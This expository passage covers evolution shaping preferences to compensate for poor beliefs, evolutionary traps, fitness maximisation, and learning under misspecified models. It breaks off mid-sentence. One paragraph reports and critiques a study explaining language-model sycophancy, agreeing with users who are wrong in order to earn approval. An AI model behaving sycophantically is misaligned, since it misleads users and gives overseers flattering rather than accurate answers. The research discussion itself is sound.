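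## Can evolution make up for poor beliefs by shaping preferences?

Accurate figures for the valley's berries help the original forager because we gave it sensible preferences and only its estimate was wrong. In real animals, natural selection shaped many preferences, and it favours animals that choose well, whatever mix of beliefs and preferences produces their choices. If an animal regularly underestimates how much an act helps it to reproduce, a liking for the act can compensate. The animal then chooses well in its usual environment despite its false beliefs, but it may choose badly in an unfamiliar one even after its beliefs become true.

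### Why creatures want food and sex

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, so it is odd that animals want food and sex for their own sake. In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels show that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants. It would eat or have sex only when doing so served that aim.

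No animal understands that much. It would have to know, for example, that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time, and how this figure varies with the partner's age and health. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust the strength of a desire far more easily than it can supply such knowledge. If some of our ancestors liked carrots slightly more than others did, those whose taste helped them most left more descendants, and none of them had to know about vitamin A. They couldn't have learned about it by trial and error either, because one life is too short to reveal how a nutrient affects births.

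In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It then either succeeds, which means surviving long enough to reproduce, or fails. The probability of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent sees only noisy signals of p and q, and it uses the same rule to estimate each probability from its signal. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and accepting adds y whether the agent succeeds or fails. Agents with different values of y compete, and those that succeed most often take over the population.

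The computer scientists Kevin Korb and Lachlan Brumley work directly with the agent's estimates, p′ and q′, in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (2015). If A is the act of accepting, its expected utility is

p′(1 + y) + (1 − p′)y = p′ + y.

Rejecting has an expected utility of q′, so the agent chooses A when p′ − q′ + y is above 0. For reproduction, A is the right choice when p − q is above 0. The agent will therefore always choose correctly if the two expressions are equal, which requires

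y = (p − q) − (p′ − q′).

Suppose that p = 0.20 and q = 0.15, and that the agent estimates q correctly but puts p at only 0.12. Without a taste for A it would reject it, since 0.12 − 0.15 is negative. The formula gives y = 0.05 − (−0.03) = 0.08, and with this taste the agent chooses A. (For this one choice, any y above 0.03 would do. The advantage of 0.08 is that it makes the agent value A at 0.20, so it also chooses correctly between A and any other option whose chances it estimates correctly.)

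### Correcting the close calls

The formula assumes that the agent always makes the same error. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that if the error varies, the best y makes the agent indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average, given what it perceives. The taste has to be right for close decisions because those are the only ones it affects.

In one example, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's estimate of q is pure noise, also uniform between 0 and 1. When the agent estimates p − q to be t, the true difference averages 1/6 + t/2. An agent with no taste for accepting (y = 0) is indifferent at t = 0, even though accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The true difference averages zero at t = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3.

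An agent can need a push even towards an act that it usually overrates. Suppose that when the agent estimates the difference at t, the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5t. When it estimates 0.6, the true average is only 0.4. But when it estimates −0.1, the true average is 0.05, so it would wrongly refuse the act. The best y here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the agent's estimates were less informative, so that the average was 0.1 + 0.1t, the best y would be 1, which is enough to override almost any estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, since we are unlikely to have good evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

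In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, selection generally cannot remove the need for tastes by fixing the agent's estimates, because the agent has to use one rule for every kind of signal. A rule that removes the need for a taste in one situation leaves it in others. Real animals are more flexible, but the argument only requires their information processing to be coarse compared with the variety of situations they face.

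### Accurate beliefs and the wrong choice

Suppose the environment changes and p falls from 0.20 to 0.08, so that rejecting A is clearly better. We can compare the agent that has a taste for A with one that wants only success and whose beliefs were accurate in the original environment.

| | Wants only success | Has a taste for A |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of p at home | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Utility of A itself (y) | 0 | 0.08 |
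| At home | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, chooses A | 0.12 − 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.05, chooses A |
| p falls and the agent does not know | 0.05, chooses A | 0.05, chooses A |
| The agent learns that p is 0.08 | 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07, rejects A | 0.08 − 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.01, chooses A |

The first agent fails only until it learns the facts. The second agent's expectations now match the environment, but it still chooses A, which gives it a 0.08 chance of success, over rejecting A, which would give it a 0.15 chance. It will stop choosing A only when p, the chance of success from A, falls below 0.07. Its preferences no longer fit the environment, although it makes no mistake by its own standards, since it values A at 0.16 and rejecting A at 0.15.

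This agent still maximises expected utility but not expected fitness, even by its own probabilities. So Tyler's claim that organisms in unfamiliar environments still maximise expected fitness, and merely expect the wrong things, can be false of an organism that looked like a perfect fitness maximiser in its usual environment. It is hard to see what makes the extra 0.08 a belief if the agent reports the true odds and bets on them when the prize has nothing to do with A, so calling it a belief that no evidence can change doesn't seem to save the claim.

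Learning the truth can harm an agent even when its environment hasn't changed. Suppose the agent with the taste for A is at home and finds a third option, with a 0.25 chance of success that it estimates correctly. It values A at 0.20, which is its estimate of 0.12 plus 0.08 for the taste, so it correctly takes the new option. If someone then tells it that p is really 0.20, the taste no longer offsets an underestimate, and the agent values A at 0.28 and goes back to it, although the new option is more likely to succeed.

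Samuelson and Swinkels give similar reasons why some fears persist even when people know they are unfounded. Many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless, but few are afraid of mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has about a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A poisonous mushroom might kill 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and make the rest ill. It is twice as deadly per meal, but the survivors learn to avoid it. Selection is therefore more likely to produce a persistent fear of swamps than of mushrooms.

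Tastes can also depend on what else is on offer. People who would leave cashews in the pantry find it hard to ignore a bowl of them on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that our ancestors judged the dangers of a hunt better than they judged the long-run value of a meal. A stronger urge to eat food already in view would then have helped them, while a stronger liking for meat in general would have sent them on too many dangerous hunts. In one numerical example, accepting an option has a utility of 1/8, and refusing it lowers utility by a further 1/4 only when it is in view. An observer who inferred a single utility for cashews from how someone treats them in the pantry would mispredict what that person does at the table, even though the person's beliefs about cashews had not changed.

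Samuelson and Swinkels therefore advise people to treat a strong urge to do something as evidence that doing it was good for their ancestors, or that their ancestors had poor information about it. The evidence is weak where the world has changed, as with the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter.

### Lasting facts and local ones

The agents in Samuelson and Swinkels's model process information badly, but *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) reaches a similar result for an individual that reasons perfectly from what it knows. In the paper's metaphor, Nature (the long process of selection) knows facts that stay constant over many generations, such as that fatty food is a vital source of energy, while the individual knows local facts, such as where the prey is and how strong it looks.

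If the individual knew both kinds of fact, it would only need to want offspring. Or Nature could give it a separate instruction for every possible local signal, which would be the trivial utility function again. Rayo and Robson think humans fit neither case, because we are born ignorant of much that matters and draw our own conclusions about the rest. They look for a utility function that reflects Nature's information but doesn't change with the individual's. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one such function always leads the individual to the best choice given all the information. It equals fitness plus a term that depends only on the individual's act and Nature's information.

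Suppose an animal chooses how much to eat, x, and its fitness is −(x − σ)², where σ is the best amount. Nature's evidence says that σ is about 10, the animal's own evidence says 6, and Nature's is three times as precise. The best estimate is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. An animal that wanted only fitness would eat 6. Rayo and Robson's formula instead gives it the utility

−(x − σ)² − 3(x − 10)².

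An animal that expects σ to be 6 maximises the average of this at x = (6 + 3 × 10)/4 = 9, the right amount. But if it moves to a place where the best amount is exactly 6, and knows this for certain, it still eats 9.

Rayo and Robson illustrate the weighting with an anecdote about hiking across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall, because hikers have to cross so many, but hikers worry more about polar bears. An inherited fear of large animals with fangs can be strong because there are few good reasons to approach one, whereas there are many good reasons to cross a river, so that decision is better left to the hiker.

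They also accept that contraception and other modern changes may have made the arrangement a poor guide to reproduction. A later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013), applies the model to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell. On this account, couples who knowingly have small families may understand what contraception does but want things that used to lead to children and no longer do. Neither this model nor Samuelson and Swinkels's measures actual human tastes, so the models show how well-informed people could come to behave this way, but not that people did.

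An organism may not even need beliefs about probabilities. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* considers an individual that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. If its utility follows the rate at which it produces expected offspring, a rule of thumb that involves no such beliefs can lead it to the evolutionarily best choice. Any rule that works for every possible set of payoffs must also make the individual choose as if it had this utility function. The individual then acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but if the rule fails, mistaken beliefs about probabilities can't explain the failure, because the rule doesn't use any.

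### Simulating the evolution of tastes

Korb and Brumley accept that tastes correct for the gap between estimated and true fitness. They object to the further claim that how much we like an act is unrelated to how much it helps us reproduce, which they attribute to both pairs of economists. They argue that if organisms underestimate good acts and overestimate bad ones, the corrections will make good acts pleasant and bad acts unpleasant. Their reasoning is correct, but it is a weak objection to Samuelson and Swinkels, who also expect acts with a large average value to have a large utility.

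To test the claim, Korb and Brumley simulated a population on a grid of 41 by 41 cells, starting with 40 agents. Each agent inherited a taste y and the estimates p′ and q′, and chose A when p′ − q′ + y was above 0. If the agent succeeded, it placed a copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, with small random changes to whichever traits could evolve. Reproduction failed if that cell was full. Each run lasted 501 steps. They did 30 runs for each setting and replaced any run in which the population died out.

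In the first experiment only tastes evolved. The third column below gives the value of y calculated from the formula for each setting, and the last column gives the average correlation between an agent's taste for A and its number of offspring.

| p and q | p′ and q′ | y needed | Correlation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.16 and 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.0125 ± 0.0063 |
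| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 | −0.0002 ± 0.0067 |
| 0.20 and 0.15 | 0.19 and 0.14 | 0 | 0.0120 ± 0.0074 |

In Korb and Brumley's explanation, the correlation is negative if agents overestimate A, zero if they are accurate and positive if they underestimate A. The third setting doesn't fit this explanation. Both estimates are 0.01 too low, so the errors cancel and the agents correctly put the difference between the acts at 0.05, which leaves no error in the comparison for a taste to offset.

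A simpler explanation is that the sign of the correlation depends on which act is better. In the third setting A is better, and only agents with a taste y below −0.05 choose the other act. They have fewer offspring, so the correlation is positive. In the first setting A is worse, and only agents with a y above 0.04 choose it, so the correlation is negative. In the second the acts are equally good, so y makes no difference. One could test the two explanations by keeping A better but having the agents overestimate it, for instance with p = 0.20, q = 0.15, p′ = 0.21 and q′ = 0.15. Korb and Brumley's explanation predicts a negative correlation in this case, and the simpler one predicts a positive correlation.

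The correlations are also tiny. A correlation of 0.012 means that differences in taste account for about 0.014 per cent of the variation in offspring. And they hold across agents that face the same two acts, whereas the disputed claim is that better acts are more enjoyable than worse ones.

In the second experiment, tastes and estimates could each start evolving at the beginning, at step 150 or not at all. When tastes evolved from the beginning and estimates never did, the average y was 0.88 for agents that underestimated A, 0.74 for accurate agents and 0.72 for agents that overestimated it. The formula predicts this order but not these sizes, because accurate agents need no taste for A and agents that overestimate it need a dislike of it. The sizes probably differ because only the sign of p′ − q′ + y affects what an agent does. If A is the better act, selection removes agents whose taste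 for A is too weak to make them choose it, but not those whose taste is far too strong.

If selection on real animals is this loose, they could have likings much stronger than they needed to make up for their errors, and would persist with an act long after learning that it had stopped working. An agent with a y of 0.74 would go on choosing A over an alternative with a 0.1 chance of success even if A never succeeded. But real animals have more than two options, and too strong a liking for one would make them neglect the others, so selection on them is probably stricter.

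Korb and Brumley also suggest that feelings evolved before the ability to predict. Among agents that underestimated A, the average taste was 0.84 when estimates began to evolve at step 150, compared with 0.63 when they evolved from the start. This fits their suggestion that later improvements in prediction do not remove established tastes, though they call their account of how cognition first evolved speculative.

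### Beetles, butterflies and bad choices

Biologists speak of an evolutionary trap when a response that once helped animals harms them after their environment changes. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles at Dongara in Western Australia, as Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts. The males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females.

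Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted the bottles. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), none left until the researchers removed it, and one held on while ants bit its genitals. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from its small bumps triggered the behaviour.

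Their full title says that the males "mistake" bottles for females, which attributes a false belief to them. But a rule of mounting anything large, brown and shiny would produce the same behaviour. The beetles' persistence favours the rule, because a belief that the bottle was a female should weaken the longer the bottle failed to act like one. But six beetles is a small sample, and a male might also persist with an unresponsive female.

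A better-documented case involves Edith's checkerspot, a North American butterfly. At Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada, its caterpillars originally fed on a small native plant, *Collinsia parviflora*. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain, on which the caterpillars survived better. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* reports that at first no females preferred to lay their eggs on the plantain, although a few accepted it readily. *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom* (Singer, 2011) reports that field experiments in the 1970s found strong selection for using it. Genetic differences accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in preference (a heritability of about 0.9). Over the following generations the population came to prefer the plantain.

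After ranching ended in 2005, tall grasses shaded the plantain and the caterpillars, which need warmth (Cosmos, *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm*). The butterfly population soon died out, even though the native plant was still abundant. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, report that butterflies that fed only on the native plant recolonised the meadow in 2013 and 2014. In a 1993 paper, they had warned that dependence on ranching could cause the population to die out, because people can change how they use land faster than butterflies can evolve.

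The butterflies' preference behaved much like y. Because it could change only over generations, it was too weak when the plantain arrived and too strong when the plantain became a death trap. But we can't distinguish an inherited preference for plantain from an inherited belief that caterpillars do well on it. We could separate the two agents in the earlier table by telling them the new value of p, but we can't tell a butterfly how its caterpillars will fare. To find evidence that preferences can be at fault when beliefs are accurate, we have to look at animals that can learn the relevant facts, such as people who use contraception.

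Another ecological trap casts doubt even on the idea of a single inherited belief. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* reports that females of another American butterfly, *Anthocharis midea*, lay eggs on invasive garlic mustard, sometimes in preference to other plants. Their caterpillars cannot survive on it and avoid eating it when they have a choice. If laying eggs on a plant expresses a belief that it is good food, then the caterpillars express the opposite belief by avoiding it. A simpler explanation is that selection shaped egg-laying and feeding separately, and that garlic mustard triggers egg-laying but not feeding.

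### Grafen's maximising agents

These animals failed after their environments changed, but biologists also disagree about whether organisms act as if they maximised fitness in the environments that shaped them. Many assume that they do, and the biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the assumption mathematically. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, he argues that population genetics describes the mechanical process of evolution, while optimisation theory describes the resulting appearance of design, with the individual as the maximising agent. A precise link between the two would justify treating organisms as agents. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) sets out such links, starting from the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait.

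The philosopher Jonathan Birch examines these links in *Fitness maximization*. He distinguishes four claims that people often conflate, and argues that none of them implies any other.

| | When the population is stable | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | It is as high as possible, at least compared with nearby gene frequencies | Selection reliably raises it |
| Individual organisms | Every organism has the fittest trait available | Selection reliably moves the population towards that point |

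The sickle-cell gene shows that a stable population can maximise average fitness even though most of its members lack the fittest trait. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.8 and people with two 0. The population settles when one gene in six is the sickle-cell version. About 69 per cent of people are then born with no copy, 28 per cent with one and 3 per cent with two. Average fitness is 0.83, and any change in the gene's frequency would lower it.

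Grafen's results concern individuals. As Birch explains them, they show that, in a wide range of models without mutation, every organism has the best of a given set of traits exactly when no gene is expected to change in frequency and selection doesn't favour any trait in the set over the others. The sickle-cell population isn't a counterexample, because selection favours resistance to malaria and so the second condition fails.

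But a population in which everyone has exactly one copy meets both conditions, even though that makeup lasts only one generation. A quarter of the children would have no copy and a quarter would have two, so average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.7, given the fitness values above. Grafen himself writes that there seems to be "an element of evasion" in how the links hold in such cases. Birch thinks the results are sound but do not show that evolution reliably arrives at the points they describe.

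A different defence relies on mutation. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. The sickle-cell population is at a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. At the last stop, every organism has the best available trait given what the others do. Birch points out that a population may never get there, because suitable mutations have to arise and selection pressures have to stay the same until they do. The theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expect populations in a newly colonised habitat to be near a temporary stop. The argument that organisms end up as maximisers is therefore weakest for organisms in unfamiliar environments.

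### The wrong kind of average

The philosopher Samir Okasha raises another difficulty, which also applies in familiar environments. His *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (2011) compares two ways of finding food. Suppose for simplicity that each unit of food leads to one offspring. The safe way always gives 5 offspring, and the risky way gives 1 or 9 with equal probability, so both average 5.

If each risk-taking animal faces its own independent coin toss, the two types do equally well in a large population. If one toss decides for all of them, as with a harsh winter, the safe type grows faster over time. Over five good years and five bad ones, the safe type multiplies by 5^10, or about 9.8 million, and the risky type by 9^5 × 1^5, or about 59,000. When the risk is shared like this, selection favours the type with the highest average logarithm of offspring, which bad years lower sharply.

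Each animal's own odds are the same in both cases, so an animal that cared only about its own number of offspring would treat the two gambles alike. Selection, however, can favour different choices in the two cases. If the safe way gave only 4 offspring, its average would be lower than the risky way's, but with a shared toss the safe type would still outgrow the risky type. Over one good year and one bad one, the safe type would multiply by 4 × 4 = 16 and the risky type by 9 × 1 = 9. So when animals share a risk, an organism that selection has shaped well need not maximise its expected number of offspring.

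Okasha also reports a result by the biologist John McNamara that bears on poor beliefs. The type that selection favours also maximises its average number of offspring when that average is calculated with distorted probabilities. The true probability of each kind of year is divided by the population's average number of offspring in such years, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and the population averages 9 offspring in good years and 3 in bad ones. The weights are then in the ratio 0.5/9 to 0.5/3, or 1 to 3, so the fittest animals act as if three years in four were bad.

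These animals would do worse if they corrected their probabilities but kept the same utilities, even though their beliefs look too pessimistic. We could equally describe them as having accurate beliefs and cautious preferences, since maximising the expected logarithm of offspring under the true probabilities leads to the same behaviour. Selection favours that behaviour whichever description we use.

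### Using the idea of an agent

According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, both titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts talk of an organism as an agent where its traits evolved for a single overall purpose, the organism's own fitness. Some genes work against this shared purpose. In certain flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing structures, which pass to offspring through the seed and not the pollen) spread by making the plant male-sterile. Sterility helps those genes, but we can't sensibly call it a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees and that people are often at odds with themselves too, so the condition may not settle when to treat something as an agent. Okasha also concludes that no theorem shows that selection maximises fitness in general, and that biologists have to justify the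 assumption with evidence.

The biologist Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that this misunderstands how biologists use the idea. Biologists ask what an organism would do if it were maximising its fitness because the answer gives them predictions to test. A trait can have an optimum without having reached it, and Gardner holds that no trait ever quite does. Birch, though a sceptic, similarly thinks models of optimal behaviour are valuable sources of hypotheses, provided nobody takes their success for granted.

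The idea of a maximising agent can still be used in this way despite the examples of the beetles and the butterflies. A biologist can work out that a male beetle would leave more offspring if it ignored bottles, see that it doesn't, and then look for the cue that misleads it. But the calculation only shows what would be best for the beetle's reproduction. It gives no reason to think that the beetle was aiming at this and misjudged the odds.

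## What if the agent cannot represent the new environment?

An agent can misjudge the odds only of something it can represent. The forager understood what a share of safe berries was, but had the wrong figure for the valley. Another agent may consider only false hypotheses, so that no change in their probabilities would give it the truth, or it may have no concept of the event that harms it. "Poor beliefs" means something different in each of these situations. The simplest is the one where the agent already considers the truth possible.

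### The truth is among the hypotheses

Suppose the forager thinks every valley is either good, with 90 per cent of its red berries safe, as at home, or bad, with only 30 per cent safe. It gives the new valley a 1 per cent chance of being bad, and the valley is bad. By Bayes's rule, each poisonous berry multiplies the odds of a bad valley by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each safe one divides them by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the forager eats ten berries and three are safe, the odds rise by a factor of 7^7/3^3, or about 30,500, from 99 to 1 against a bad valley to about 308 to 1 in favour. Bayesian learning corrects mismatched expectations like this if the agent gives the truth some probability at the start and keeps receiving evidence that favours the truth over the alternatives.

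The forager's own choices can prevent it from getting that evidence. It stops eating once its estimate of the safe share falls below two thirds, and three poisonous berries at the start lower the estimate to 0.43. Stopping is right if the valley is bad. In a good valley, the first three berries are all poisonous only one time in a thousand, but a forager that unlucky gives up food worth 7 a berry, and if it can learn only by eating, it never learns that the valley is good.

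A forager that planned ahead might eat a fourth berry, at an average loss of about 7, in case the valley was good after all. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) ask whether such foresight is enough. In one of their examples, a firm chooses an amount of advertising, x, and sees sales of α + βx plus random noise. Its profit is sales minus x²/2. The firm doesn't know α or β, but its prior covers every possible pair of values.

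Let α and β both be 10. The best choice is then x = 10, for an average profit of 10 + 100 − 50 = 60. Now suppose the firm believes that α is 26 and β is 8. It chooses x = 8 and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. Average sales really are 10 + 80 = 90, so nothing the firm sees contradicts its beliefs. It makes an average profit of 58 and thinks that x = 10 would bring only 56.

The firm could vary x to learn the true slope. But Kaji and colleagues show that near such a belief, the cost and value of a small experiment both shrink with the square of its size. For any firm that discounts the future, the value becomes too small to justify the continued variation that learning requires. If the firm starts out nearly certain of a belief close to the false one, the probability that it stays there can be arbitrarily close to one. Kaji and colleagues also prove more generally that if the firm's prior gives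 a total probability of one to the cases that satisfy their regularity conditions, a firm that follows an optimal policy is certain never to learn the true effect of its acts, and can know this in advance. Only a firm that does not discount the future could justify learning the whole truth. The result assumes that all evidence comes from the firm's own choices, so figures from a competitor's campaign could change it.

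"Poor beliefs" has its ordinary meaning here, since the firm has a false belief and could have had the true one. But the false belief is about acts the firm doesn't take, so more experience of the same kind will not correct it.

### When every hypothesis is false

Economists and statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them is true. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but allows only two possible chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.7 against 0.2 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so a head and a tail together multiply them by about 1.31. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds have grown by a factor of about 800,000, and the agent is practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.7.

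The statistician Robert Berk proved a general theorem about this in 1966. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian's probabilities concentrate on the hypotheses nearest to the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p gives the true probabilities and q those of a hypothesis, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)], summed over the possible observations y.

This divergence is the average amount by which the log probability of an observation is lower under the hypothesis than under the truth. For the coin, the hypothesis 0.7 has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087, and the hypothesis 0.2 has a divergence of 0.223. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the reasoning behind the theorem. Over t observations, the log odds between two hypotheses change by roughly t times the difference between their divergences, here 0.136t, so the hypothesis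 with the larger divergence eventually loses all its weight.

An agent that has settled on a 0.7 chance of heads expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 from a bet that costs 0.6 and returns 1 on heads. If the true chance is 0.5, it loses 0.1 per bet on average. Had it settled on 0.2, a worse description of the coin, it would have refused the bet and lost nothing. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) has an example where the agent bets on the wrong side. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent allows only 0.9 or 0.4. It settles on 0.4, bets on tails at even odds and loses an average of 0.2 a toss, although it could have declined to bet.

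The agent should find this result very surprising. If the chance of heads were 0.7, the probability of 500 heads or fewer in 1,000 tosses would be less than one in 10^39. But Bayes's rule only compares the agent's hypotheses with each other, and a 0.2 chance of heads fits the result even less well.

AI researchers use "realizability" for the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. An agent that is part of its environment usually can't satisfy this assumption, because a complete model of the environment would have to include the agent and its model. The agent might have a short, true description of the environment, such as the laws of physics, but be unable to work out what follows from it. Even without realizability, Bayes's rule limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of any one hypothesis. The total gap, measured in log probability, is at most ln(1/w),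 where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. If the coin watcher began with a weight of one half on 0.7, it can never fall more than ln 2, or about 0.69, behind an agent that was certain of 0.7 from the start. This limit doesn't prevent the agent from making losing bets when 0.7 leads to them.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that other ways of updating can do better than Bayes's rule when every hypothesis is false. In the coin example, an agent could do better by keeping a weight of 0.6 on the 0.7 hypothesis and 0.4 on the 0.2 hypothesis. It would then give heads a probability of 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.5, and would refuse the bet. But it would give two heads in a row a probability of 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.31, when the true probability is 0.25, and no other weights on these two hypotheses would make all its predictions correct.

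The coin watcher may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so it can still be maximising expected utility even though its beliefs are poor. The problem is the range of hypotheses it considers, which evidence about the coin cannot fix.

### When the agent's acts shape the evidence

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent bets. Often, though, an agent's acts affect what it observes, so the hypothesis that fits best depends on what the agent does, which in turn depends on the hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo define a stable point of this loop. For a single agent, a strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

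1. The strategy is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest average divergence from the truth, where each act counts in proportion to how often the strategy chooses it.

One of their cases, from a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns an instructor who praises or criticises students. Performances are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so feedback has no effect. The instructor doesn't realise that an unusual performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and believes that the next performance will equal this one plus an effect of praise or criticism. The instructor wants students to do well, but lying, by criticising a good performance or praising a bad one, reduces the instructor's utility by k times the size of that performance.

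Suppose the instructor praises performances above 1 and criticises the rest. The criticised performances average −0.29 and the performances that follow them average 0, so criticism seems to add 0.29. The praised performances average 1.53 and those that follow them average 0, so praise seems to take away 1.53. Criticism therefore looks better than praise by 1.81. If k is 1.81, the penalty for criticising a performance of 1 equals the apparent gain, so a cutoff of 1 is optimal given these beliefs. The beliefs are also the best fit to what happens under that cutoff, so this is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The instructor praises 16 per cent of performances, whereas one who knew the truth would praise half.

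Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the behaviour may not settle on one act. In another of their cases, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. It thinks demand is a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true line through the two points is 42 − 4 × price, so the true values of a and b are both outside the monopolist's ranges.

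| Price it keeps charging | Average sales | A line it allows that fits | Revenue it expects at 2 | Revenue it expects at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 37 − 3.5 × price | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 34 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |

Charging either price produces evidence that the other is better. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that demand is 40 − (10/3) × price, which makes the two prices look equally good. It never learns that 2 is better, so it continues to charge 10 occasionally and loses 48 in revenue each time. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that set prices by Thompson sampling. If using each of a firm's demand models produces evidence for another, its prices will keep varying however much data it collects.

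*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to language models. It treats sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, as optimal for an agent that cannot distinguish approval from correctness. Agreeing earns approval, which fits the agent's false picture of what users want. The paper reports that experiments on six families of models match the patterns the theory predicts. But a trained habit of agreeing could produce the same behaviour without any belief about users. The researcher also chooses which hypotheses to attribute to the model. If that choice is unrestricted, it is too easy to make behaviour look optimal, just as the dogmatic priors make any fixed rule optimal for AIXI. The explanation is more informative if one set of hypotheses, chosen in advance, predicts behaviour under many different rewards.

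### Which false models survive

These agents never consider replacing their models. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021; a version was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026) studies an agent that does. It uses one model at a time and switches to a rival if the rival makes the data more probable by a set factor, such as 20. Suppose the coin watcher follows this rule and someone suggests that the coin might be fair. The odds in favour of a fair coin grow by about 9% a toss, so they typically pass 20 after about 35 tosses, and the agent replaces 0.7 with 0.5.

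Ba proves that some false models can survive against every rival, including the correct model. Such a model must have a stable equilibrium in which it predicts exactly what the agent observes, though it may be wrong about acts the agent avoids. The agent's prior must also give enough weight to the versions of the model that support this equilibrium, which means more than 1/20 if the switching factor is 20. A simple false model can therefore outlast the correct one if the correct one spreads its prior over many more possibilities and loses an early comparison by chance.

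An earlier version, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, applies this to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they never see evidence against their pessimism, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like. Ba also finds that overconfidence in one's own ability tends to last longer than underconfidence.

These results depend on the agent's influence on the evidence. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) shows that if the agent's actions don't affect the data, a misspecified model never survives against a correct one. So if an agent's false model persists, either its actions keep it from seeing the evidence against that model, or it has never considered the correct one.

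Natural selection favours models that lead to better acts. Ba describes work by Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani in which a population keeps its false model because a mutation that fits the data better leads to worse acts. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) also evaluates models by their payoffs, in settings where several agents interact and a false belief can be an advantage. A false model can be part of a combination that works, just as a taste can make up for an underestimate.

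### Distrusting one's own model

An agent can also suspect that all its hypotheses are false without having a better one. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes this suspicion from two better-known kinds of uncertainty, risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the agent has settled on one set of probabilities but is uncertain about outcomes. Under ambiguity, it assumes that one of several sets is correct but doesn't know which. An agent concerned about misspecification allows that all of the sets may be wrong.

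Lanzani proposes a way to act on the concern. For each hypothesis q, the agent values an act at

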